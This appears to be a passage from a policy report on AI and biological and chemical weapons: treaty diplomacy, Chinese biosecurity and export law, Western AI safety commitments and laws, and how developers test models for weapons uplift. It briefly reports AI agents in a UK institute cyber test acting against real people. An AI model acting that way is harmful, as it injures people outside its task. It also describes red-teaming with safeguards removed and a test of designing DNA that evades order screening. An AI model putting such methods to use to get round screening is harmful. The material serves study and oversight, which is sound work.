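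In diplomatic language, "endorsing" a document means approving it, "taking note of" it usually implies neither approval nor disapproval, and "acknowledging" it falls somewhere in between. China had therefore already accepted "acknowledge" in place of "endorse" and was refusing to weaken the verb again to "take note of". None of the three would have made the guidelines binding, although a stronger verb might have encouraged universities and funders to use them.

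Guthrie's report gives no reason for the American proposal. In 2021, by contrast, the State Department supported the drafting and praised the academies' endorsement. The Trump administration may object to the contents, or it may only be unwilling to recognize a Chinese initiative in a BWC document. The State Department's silence in 2021 about China's presentation is weak evidence for the second explanation.

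According to *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (Guthrie, 2026), the session ended on 21 August with only a brief procedural report. Any wording delegates had settled on for the guidelines therefore remained provisional when the final talks opened in December.

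## How Chinese law carries out the treaties

The treaties bind China as a state and apply to its laboratories, exporters and companies only through Chinese law. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the laws that carry out the BWC, beginning with an amendment to the Criminal Law in December 2001. The amendment made it a crime against public security to illegally make, trade, transport, store or release poisons or infectious pathogens. Export rules for biological goods followed in 2002, the Biosecurity Law in 2021, and a single set of rules for all dual-use exports in December 2024.

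Separate regulations on controlled chemicals cover chemical factories, and China's State Council Information Office lists them among the country's non-proliferation laws. The accompanying list of chemicals follows the CWC's schedules and adds the unscheduled organic chemicals that states must declare. A factory manager can use it to work out whether the plant must report its output and whether the OPCW may inspect it.

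### The Biosecurity Law

China's legislature adopted the Biosecurity Law in October 2020, and it took effect in April 2021. The law applies to eight kinds of activity, including epidemic control, biotechnology, laboratory safety, and the control of invasive species and drug-resistant microbes. One of its ten chapters covers both biological weapons and bioterrorism.

Article 61 of the *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (China Daily translation, 2020) bans anyone from developing, making, acquiring, storing, possessing or using biological weapons. It also bans instigating, financing or assisting others to obtain them. The law's definition of a biological weapon closely follows Article I of the BWC, including the general purpose criterion. The ban on assistance goes further than Article III of the BWC because it also covers help to private people. A Chinese AI company that knowingly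 helped a customer develop a biological weapon would therefore break the law, even though Article 61 does not mention AI.

The law sorts biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. According to China Daily's translation of Article 38, only organisations legally established in China may do high-risk or medium-risk work, and they must first get approval or file a record with the authorities. They must also assess the risks and prepare an emergency plan. Article 39 requires buyers of certain important equipment and biological materials to register them so that officials can trace them. Individuals may not buy or hold the listed items at all, so an amateur could break the law well before making a weapon.

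Penalties are much heavier for prohibited biotechnology work than for unapproved work on dangerous microbes. An organisation that does prohibited biotechnology work can be fined 1 million to 10 million yuan, or 10 to 20 times its illegal income if that income is at least 1 million yuan. The people responsible can be banned from related biotechnology work for ten years to life. Under the State Council's laboratory regulations, as revised in 2018, local officials order a high-security laboratory doing unapproved work on dangerous microbes to stop, make it destroy the microbes or hand them over, and issue a warning. Managers lose their posts only if the work spreads disease or has other serious consequences, and they may then face prosecution.

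Health officials supervise laboratories that handle human pathogens, agriculture officials supervise those that handle animal diseases, and the science ministry has overseen biotechnology research. Article 10 of the law gives the leading role to the central body for national security, which is a Communist Party commission. The legislature amended the law in April 2024, mainly by moving control of human genetic resources from the science ministry to the health authorities.

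Rules adopted by Beijing Jiaotong University (2024) show how a university applies these duties in its laboratories. The university cites the Biosecurity Law and the laboratory regulations as its authority, makes each college responsible for safety training and emergency drills, and forbids laboratories above the second of China's four biosafety levels. Its students are therefore subject to rules that derive partly from the BWC.

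The ministries that enforce the Biosecurity Law would be unlikely to expose a secret weapons programme approved by the government, because they answer to the same leadership that would have ordered it. Although national law can carry out the duty to control private people, it cannot reassure other governments about the state's own conduct.

### An export from application to penalty

The Export Control Law of 2020 and the dual-use regulations of 2024 govern trade in goods with both civilian and military uses. The regulations replaced the separate biological export rules. China Daily's *China issues regulations on export control of dual use items* notes that the 2024 regulations cover technologies and services as well as goods, especially those that could help design, develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction.

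Suppose a Chinese manufacturer wants to sell a fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes, to a vaccine company abroad. If the fermenter is on the dual-use control list, the manufacturer needs a licence from the Ministry of Commerce. To apply, the manufacturer submits the contract, a technical description, and documents that identify the final user and the intended use. The user must promise not to change that use or pass the fermenter to anyone else without the ministry's permission.

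The ministry normally has 45 working days to decide. It considers China's security and international obligations, how sensitive the machine is, where it is going, and who will use it. If the ministry approves, the manufacturer presents the licence at the border. Customs officers release listed goods only after checking that the licence is valid, according to an exporters' guide from Zhongshen.

A smaller fermenter might not be on the list, but the manufacturer could still need a licence under the catch-all clause in Article 12 of the Export Control Law. This clause applies when an exporter knows, should know, or has been warned by the ministry that an item may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, serve terrorism or endanger China's security. It is useful against a programme that deliberately buys equipment just below the listed specifications, but it relies on the seller noticing something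 suspicious or on officials having good intelligence.

If the manufacturer ships a listed fermenter without a licence, the fine depends on the value of the sale. For sales of at least 500,000 yuan, the fine is five to ten times the value, so selling a 600,000-yuan machine could bring a fine of 3 million to 6 million yuan. For smaller sales, the fine is 500,000 to 5 million yuan. The ministry can also confiscate the proceeds and refuse the company's licence applications for five years, and prosecutors can bring charges if the conduct amounts to a crime.

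Since 15 September 2026, officials have also been able to stop Chinese citizens from leaving the country if they break export control rules and may endanger industrial or technological security. According to a Shenzhen government trade bulletin (2026), the harm need only be possible, and the rule sets no maximum length for the ban. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on export controls, cites reports that Chinese authorities were already using such bans in March, when they barred the head of the AI company Manus from leaving the country during a takeover by Meta.

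The ministry may put foreign buyers that break their promises on its control list. According to the law firm Han Kun (2026), Chinese exporters may not sell any dual-use item to a company on this list, and foreigners may not transfer dual-use items of Chinese origin to one. Buyers on a separate watch list face closer checks.

The 2024 regulations could apply to some AI exports. A biological design tool that could help produce a weapon might count as technology, and running it for a foreign customer might count as a service. The catch-all clause would then require a licence if the company had reason to suspect the customer. The clause is poorly suited to general-purpose chatbots, because the company usually knows little about any one customer.

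### Rules for AI services

China's most direct official statements on AI and these weapons are in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national cybersecurity standards committee first published in September 2024. That edition warned that AI could greatly reduce the expertise needed to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to exclude sensitive data on these subjects from training material. The 2025 edition also warned that extremists could combine a model's general scientific knowledge with its ability to retrieve further information. Another edition followed in September 2026.

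The framework is guidance. A company that ignored its advice on training data would not break the law for that reason alone.

The binding Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. They prohibit content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism. A provider that finds a user breaking the law must respond, for example by restricting or suspending the user's service, keep records, and report the matter to the authorities. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. China therefore relies on developers too, but it makes some of their safeguards compulsory.

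The measures do not mention biological or chemical weapons. A supporting technical document from February 2024 tells providers to pay attention to this danger, but its detailed tests concentrate on political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights. Under those tests, a model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer. A model could do well on them and still give useful answers to a skilled chemist, because they do not measure uplift. The measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they would not cover a powerful model used only inside a laboratory.

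Stronger requirements may come through technical standards. The Standardization Administration of China's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) ordered work on 29 mandatory national standards, including one on basic safety requirements for AI agents. That standard could require companies to test whether their agents would help with weapons.

### The October 2026 draft

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 concern AI (including models, agents and computing clusters), 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the technologies and require licences for the other 26.

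The draft is based on the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology imports and exports, according to the two ministries' announcement (2026). It is not based on the Export Control Law, which has a clause on weapons of mass destruction and a system of checks on end users. The Foreign Trade Law permits restrictions for a wider range of reasons, including economic ones. The draft could help prevent weapons development, but its legal basis does not make that its main purpose.

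The ministry's explanation focuses on cyberattacks. The rules would ban the export of AI that generates and alters malicious code, which the ministry warned non-state actors might obtain, Xinhua reported. Exporting AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would require a licence. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the ban would also cover core technology of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or central government work. These rules would mostly protect China's own secrets and systems. The proposed controls on pathogen-related technologies, which are outside the AI section, are the most clearly connected to biological weapons.

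The treatment of a restricted AI technology would depend on how it left China:

| Form of export | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Installing a restricted model abroad | Licence required |
| Installing it on the company's own cloud abroad, where risks are relatively controllable | Automatic licence available |
| Publishing restricted technology as open source | Automatic licence available |
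| Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Access through a website, app or programming interface | Outside the controls |
| Running a lightweight version on a user's own device | Outside the controls |

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology itself moves from China to another country. Under this test, a foreign user who asks a Chinese chatbot for help receives an answer but not the technology. The test suits a government that wants to keep valuable know-how in China while its companies sell services abroad. But the answer may be what matters for preventing weapons, and the draft would not affect it. The exemption for published technology is easier to justify, because people abroad may already have copies. New open-source releases would be allowed almost as soon as the company reported them.

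The public could comment until 15 November. From the day of the announcement, companies had to register certain transfers of the listed technologies, giving the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The requirement covers outright sales, licences for use abroad, and changes that put a technology's owner under foreign control. Officials will therefore learn who is buying, which could help them spot suspicious customers.

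The final rules may also be only one part of China's policy. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that authorities had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits could cover the online services that the October draft does not.

### DNA orders and other gaps

The Biosecurity Law does not expressly require companies that make DNA to check their orders or customers, so screening depends on more general rules. Article 61 would apply to a supplier that knowingly helped someone build a weapon. Article 39 could require buyers to register synthetic DNA if the government put it on the list of traceable materials. Export controls cover genetic material from certain dangerous pathogens. But a supplier filling a domestic order can comply with the Biosecurity Law's general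 provisions without checking the sequence against those of known pathogens.

Some Chinese suppliers have voluntarily accepted stricter rules. BGI and GenScript have belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members agree to screen sequences and customers. A buyer who wanted to avoid these checks could look for a company outside the group.

The Chinese scholars Huo, Wang and Li (2025) found that the amended Biosecurity Law lagged behind gene editing and synthetic biology, especially on risk assessment and international cooperation. They recommend a procedure for updating the rules as the technology changes. AI makes this more urgent because design tools can produce sequences that are not on any control list.

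*The concept transformation and regulation adjustment of criminal law legislation* (2024), from Yantai University's law school, proposes a new offence of endangering the safety of a pathogen laboratory, which would apply once an act created a specific danger. This would address the weakness in the laboratory regulations, where the most serious consequences come only after harm has occurred. The paper also proposes making organisations criminally liable for some gene-editing offences that now apply only to individuals.

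Foreign analysts have complained that the Biosecurity Law lacks detail. Soon after the legislature adopted it, the Jamestown Foundation noted in *China's new biosecurity law gives limited insight into government priorities* that the law called for an early-warning system but gave little indication of how the system would work. Much of the law leaves such details to ministries, so its effect depends on regulations, lists and local officials.

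Evidence of enforcement is uneven. The State Council Information Office says agencies promptly investigate export violations, but its 2025 policy paper does not give the number of cases or penalties. Large fines may deter nobody if officials rarely find violations. OPCW inspections provide an outside check on declared chemical factories, but biological laboratories get no such inspections.

### Treaty duties, domestic security and trade

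The Chinese government presents these laws as a way to meet its international obligations. The Biosecurity Law supports this view, since its weapons ban repeats the central idea of the BWC and its Article 6 commits the state to fulfilling the treaties it has joined. China adopted its biological export list in 2002 and expanded it in 2006, years before its current technology dispute with the United States, so trade rivalry cannot explain why the list exists.

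The same law is also about domestic security. Its opening articles list safeguarding national security as its first purpose and place biosecurity within Xi Jinping's "holistic" approach to national security, which covers society, technology and the economy as well as military threats. Article 4 requires the Communist Party to lead biosecurity work. Qin Tianbao, a law professor at Wuhan University, told CGTN (2021) that the law helps to carry out this approach and that COVID-19 had sped up the law's adoption. These aims are compatible with the BWC, since a government that fears bioterrorism at home has its own reasons to control pathogens.

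The argument that China uses the laws as trade leverage is strongest for export controls. On 5 August 2026 the commerce ministry ordered stricter reviews of drone-related exports to the United States, citing non-proliferation among its reasons, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026). It announced sanctions on American organisations the same day. CISTEC's *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置* (2026) treats the drone controls as part of a package of retaliation for American restrictions on Chinese technology and imports. The United States already has advanced drones and missiles, so slowing its purchases of Chinese drones would do little to stop weapons spreading.

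China has also loosened controls as part of trade diplomacy. In December 2024 it banned exports of several important minerals to the United States under its dual-use rules. Eleven months later, after a trade truce, the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) order *公布调整实施商务部公告2024年第46号的决定* (2025) suspended the ban until 27 November 2026, although a trade deal would not normally remove a proliferation risk.

China used the same powers against other countries in 2026. In February the ministry put 20 Japanese organisations on its control list and another 20 on its watch list. It said those on the control list had helped strengthen Japan's military. In July it added 14 organisations from the European Union to the control list. Western governments also use export controls for strategic purposes. For example, the United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips.

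On balance, the bans on biological and chemical weapons carry out treaty duties, while the government also uses the wider export control system in trade and military rivalry. The October draft belongs mainly to that wider system, given its legal basis and its emphasis on cyberattacks and core technology. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it "does not target any specific country, region or entity". Even so, a foreign laboratory that is refused a Chinese biological model might suspect a commercial or political motive, and China has long made the same complaint about Western export controls.

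## Why Western governments rely on AI developers

Western governments started with promises from AI developers, whereas China's rules for public AI services make some safeguards compulsory. In July 2023, seven American companies told the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, partly with independent experts, for risks that included biosecurity, according to a fact sheet reprinted by HSToday. Governments have since set up their own testing institutes and passed some laws, but developers still do most of the safety work. Officials and outside analysts have each given reasons for this.

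### Official reasons and later explanations

Much of the Western concern is about small groups. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites assessments that models are "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to obtain biological weapons. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report led by President Biden's former homeland security adviser, argues that language models help organised non-state groups most directly.

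A treaty between states does little to deter such people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and also tried and failed to make biological weapons, although Japan had belonged to the BWC since 1982. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues attribute that failure to specific gaps in the cult's knowledge that current AI systems could plausibly have filled. If they are right, a model that refuses to provide that knowledge offers protection that a treaty cannot.

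But treaties may still influence small groups indirectly. CGSR (2026), a workshop summary from a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, notes that hardly anyone has used biological weapons even though the technical barriers seem low, and suggests that the taboo may be stronger than people often assume. The BWC helps maintain that taboo. The argument about small groups also does not apply to governments with weapons programmes. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues expect those governments to get around controls on commercial suppliers.

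Western governments also rely on developers because, while a model is on its developer's computers, nobody else can test it, retrain it or delay its release without the developer's cooperation. This is why even governments that want binding rules place the first duties on companies, but it does not justify making those duties voluntary. Tim Fist of CNAS, another Washington think tank, argued in its notes on the July promises that there should probably be limits on developers' freedom to distribute models that could threaten national security (CNAS, 2023).

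Governments also lacked expertise in AI. President Trump made a similar point in September 2026, when he told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. But a 2024 report from the US Department of Homeland Security warned that companies had "inconsistent access" to specialists in chemical and biological threats, according to FedScoop. Governments employ many of those specialists, and much of what they know is secret, so good testing needs both governments and companies. The American government's ability to contribute has since weakened, because it has stood down several biosecurity institutions, including the White House office that coordinated them, according to CGSR.

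The explanation that treaties are too slow comes mainly from analysts. It is plausible, since the BWC's members are slow to reach consensus. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the BWC's resources as meagre, but concludes that governments should strengthen the treaty. American officials have objected more to international control itself than to its pace. At a summit in India in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, spoke of rejecting global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

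In the United States, the best-documented reason is economic and strategic competition. PBS reported that in May 2026 Trump refused to sign a draft order on AI testing, saying that the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". According to the law firm King & Spalding, the White House later said that overseeing models would be government overreach, with "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

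The influence of industry's preferences is harder to judge. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill with stricter duties than the state's present law, and the governor vetoed it. But in June 2026, Anthropic asked for legal duties. Some companies' opposition to particular laws does not establish that lobbying decided federal policy, because the Trump administration had its own objections to regulation.

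### From Bletchley to the Trump administration

Biden followed the July promises with an executive order in October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, and set a lower reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Days later, Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Its declaration had 28 signatories, including China, according to MeriTalk, and named biotechnology as an area of particular concern.

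Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of the summit. These government bodies could bring weapons specialists and AI researchers together to test models, usually with the developer's agreement. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Each company would define the level at which a severe risk became intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below that level, and not develop or release a model if it could not. One of the 16 was the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, so this approach was never exclusively Western. The companies set their own thresholds, and the commitments included no penalty for breaking them.

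Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025 (CGTN). Developers no longer had to report test results, but voluntary testing continued. CAISI has agreements with major developers to examine models before release, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026 (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*).

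In June 2026 Trump signed a revised order asking developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Mondaq notes that the order expressly creates no power to license models or approve their release, but that companies may feel obliged to take part because refusing could invite scrutiny.

The order adds little on biological weapons. Its classified tests measure cyber capabilities, so federal testing for biological and chemical risk still depends mostly on CAISI's agreements, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finished the framework for the new tests in August but had not published it. Americans for Responsible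 Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to release it.

### Promises that are becoming law

The European Union has gone furthest, with an AI Act that requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They must test for these risks, decide before release whether the remaining danger is acceptable, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. They must normally also use independent evaluators, with exceptions such as when a company cannot find qualified ones.

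Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

In the United States, the binding rules come from individual states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. All three laws address catastrophic risk. The Illinois bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition includes giving "expert-level assistance" with making or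 releasing a biological or chemical weapon.

Law firms disagree about New York's figure. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives it as 100 people, but Latham & Watkins and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describe New York's definition as essentially the same as the others. Skadden's number matches the act as New York's legislature first passed it, before amending it.

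These laws are much narrower than the treaties. Under the CWC, a poison used to kill one person is a chemical weapon, but a developer could comply with all three state laws without doing anything about the risk that its model might help with such a killing.

| Measure | What the developer must do about biological and chemical risk | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Test for the risk, reduce it and report serious incidents | EU AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators |
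| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | State emergency office receives reports; attorney general enforces |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | New office in the state's financial regulator; attorney general enforces |
| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents; pay for a yearly audit from 2028 | Independent auditor and state emergency agency |
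| White House accord | Set up internal controls that cover biosecurity and chemical threats | Company safety team, outside auditor and board committee |

California can seek up to $1 million in fines per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the European limit would be €300 million. A large developer could easily afford a single state fine, so the state laws probably work more through publicity and the risk of lawsuits.

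None of the three state laws sets a level of biological capability at which a company must withhold a model. They mostly require each company to write its own rules, publish them and keep to them. Unlike under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignores its published framework now breaks the law. Illinois is the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the auditors will assess whether companies comply with the act, which is a narrower job than deciding whether a model is safe.

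Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national framework. The framework is fragile because Congress has already tried to override state AI laws and could try again.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord of fewer than 400 words. The companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", have an outside auditor assess them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) reports that the controls cover biosecurity and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity. Microsoft, which develops its own models, did not sign.

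The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold the first board reviews by then. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

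Companies face no legal penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood that they "have to self-police", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP who would punish a company that failed to comply, but he also thought companies could not simply ignore such a code while calls for regulation were growing.

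### Differences between Western governments

The EU has a regulator with legal powers, while the US federal government relies on agreements and leaves binding rules to the states. Britain has built expertise in its AI Security Institute but has no law requiring developers to submit their models for testing.

The institute's access therefore depends on the companies and, increasingly, on Washington. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British testers until American authorities had reviewed them. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). If American reviews regularly come first, Britain may receive models too late to influence their release.

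In August, the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, added live monitoring and resumed most testing, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

Western governments also disagree about whether testing should be compulsory. On 21 September 2026 more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, called for mandatory tests and independent reviews of the most advanced models. AFP notes that the United States, Britain, France, China and Russia did not sign. France is nevertheless bound by the EU's AI Act. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adopted in November by a group of governments and companies, states that no state, company or international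 organisation can manage all the risks alone.

### Outside checks on developers

Critics say companies are assessing their own work. Elon Musk, who signed the White House accord for xAI, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework". Raj Panjabi, a former White House biosecurity official, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis (Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*). China makes a related complaint about company-led frameworks.

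The criticism was largely fair in 2023 and is less so now. CAISI and the British institute test models that they did not build, the EU's code normally requires outside evaluators, and Illinois will require audits. Private groups also run checks on their own initiative. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, now regularly puts 542 biology questions to models from ten developers to see which dangerous requests they refuse and which harmless ones they answer. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that most models behaved steadily in the first month. But one Anthropic model went from answering about 37 per cent of the harmless questions to 57 per cent in early November, a change that a yearly audit could easily miss.

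These checks still have gaps. Under the White House accord, companies choose and pay their own auditors, who have a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. CAISI can examine a model before release only if the developer agrees. Government testing can lack independence too. Under the June order, the director of the National Security Agency both helps set the standard for cyber capability and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors because they do not depend on developers for money. This could also work for biology if the centres had the right specialists.

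Independent auditing would not make up for poor tests. Experts at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) repeatedly complained that testing was falling behind what the models could do. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) warned governments against requiring assessments that lack a sound theory of how a model would lead to physical harm. An auditor can confirm that a company ran every test in its framework, but if the tests measure the wrong thing, the public will learn little about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

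## How developers test models for weapons-relevant capability

Before releasing a model, large AI developers test what it can do, or help a person do, in dangerous fields such as biology and chemistry. They use the results of these capability evaluations to help decide how much protection the model needs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the safety report published with the model in September, describes one evaluation from beginning to end. Anthropic released the same model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1, with stricter safeguards.

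### Threats and thresholds

Anthropic bases its tests on two hypothetical threats. In the first, people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, try to make a known biological or chemical weapon. In the second, a well-funded team tries to develop a new weapon but lacks a specialist whose expertise few people in the world share.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, sets two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one, CB-1, if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and deploy a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It crosses the higher one, CB-2, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons. According to the footnotes, a team seeking such a weapon might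 have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities, the scarce experts might number in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19.

OpenAI sets its thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it said in May 2026 was still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). A model reaches the "High" level if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from the newsletter AI Lab Watch. The "Critical" level covers helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or doing the work without human involvement. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework set its threshold at helping people with low to medium resources in a way that would add to expected harm on a severe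 scale.

The lower thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI describe much the same person, someone with basic training who wants to make a known weapon. Neither company says how many such people would have to succeed for a model to reach the threshold. According to the AI Lab Watch critique, OpenAI's wording could mean 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them.

The companies also measure help against different starting points. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic uses those of 2023. Both use a fixed date because if developers compared each model with whatever was already on the market, every new model would look only slightly more dangerous than the last, and the danger could grow substantially without any model crossing a threshold.

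Anthropic (2026) revised its CB-2 threshold on 26 May 2026 to fit the threat it had in mind. The earlier wording covered models that could significantly help groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that, read very literally, this already described Claude Mythos Preview and many other models, because they made such teams more productive in general. Under the new wording, the damage need not be as great, but the model must replace a specialist, which is much more than significant help.

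The change mattered in June, when Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, though it called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced groups. Under the old wording, it would have been hard for Anthropic to conclude this and still judge that the model fell short, unless it had relied on the requirement for a catastrophe far worse than COVID-19.

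### Question sets and automated tasks

The best-known question set is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It has 322 questions, with images, about practical problems in virology. Expert virologists scored 22 per cent on average, and an OpenAI model beat most specialists in 2025. Mythos 5.1 scored 58 per cent.

VCT scores have hardly changed in 2026. Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent in April, Mythos 5 scored 59 per cent and Claude Opus 5 scored 55 per cent. When Anthropic ran Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on an older version of the test software, Opus 5 scored higher, so a gap of a few points means little. All three models score so far above the expert average that Anthropic no longer learns anything about a new model by checking whether it beats that average.

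Anthropic's other automated tests use tasks, and for each it set a level in advance that it would consider notable.

| Test | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | Expert average of 22% | 58% |
| Two long virology planning tasks | Above 80% | 81% and 87% |
| Designing DNA that avoids order screening | All five criteria met for all 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 pathogens |
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their function | 75th percentile of human participants | Exceeded |
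| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Exceeded |

The two planning tasks have the same weakness as the VCT. *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives scores from 79 to 100 per cent for the models that Anthropic tested in April. Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because its automatic grading can reject designs that might work and accept others that would not produce a functioning virus.

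The RNA test is more informative because the company Dyno Therapeutics has given the same task to 57 of the strongest American job candidates in machine learning for biology since 2018. Participants receive RNA sequences with experimental scores but aren't told what the scores measure. They have to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score well. Neither the sequences nor the objectives are public, so a model cannot have memorised the answers. One of Mythos 5.1's eight attempts beat the best human at prediction. Anthropic considers skill at designing such sequences necessary for many routes to a new weapon but insufficient for any of them.

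### Work with specialists

Because models now pass most of the automated tests, Anthropic relies heavily on red teaming, in which people try to get dangerous help from a model and judge what they receive. For Mythos 5.1, specialists in biology, chemistry and biosecurity developed catastrophic scenarios with an earlier version whose safeguards Anthropic had removed. They rated its help from 0, for nothing more than textbooks and simple web searches provide, to 4, for insights that only a world-leading expert could offer.

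The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median rating of 2, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No specialist has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. The biologists found Mythos 5.1 very good at choosing scenarios, planning logistics and reviewing scientific literature. But some of its figures for yields and doses were guesses, and it made errors of scale by factors of ten or more. It also dismissed practical obstacles until users challenged it.

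Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them into their plans. This suggests that a novice would gain less than the model's knowledge implies, because a novice would often miss a wrong dose or an impossible yield. Specialists' ratings are therefore an imperfect guide to CB-1, which is about people with basic training.

Anthropic also gives teams a harmless problem of similar difficulty to test whether a model can make up for missing expertise. In one exercise, five biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using language models, and each pair had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Only two of the biologists knew plant diseases well. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best of the other three teams beat one of them on every measure. Five teams are too few to establish how much of the gap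 in expertise the model closed.

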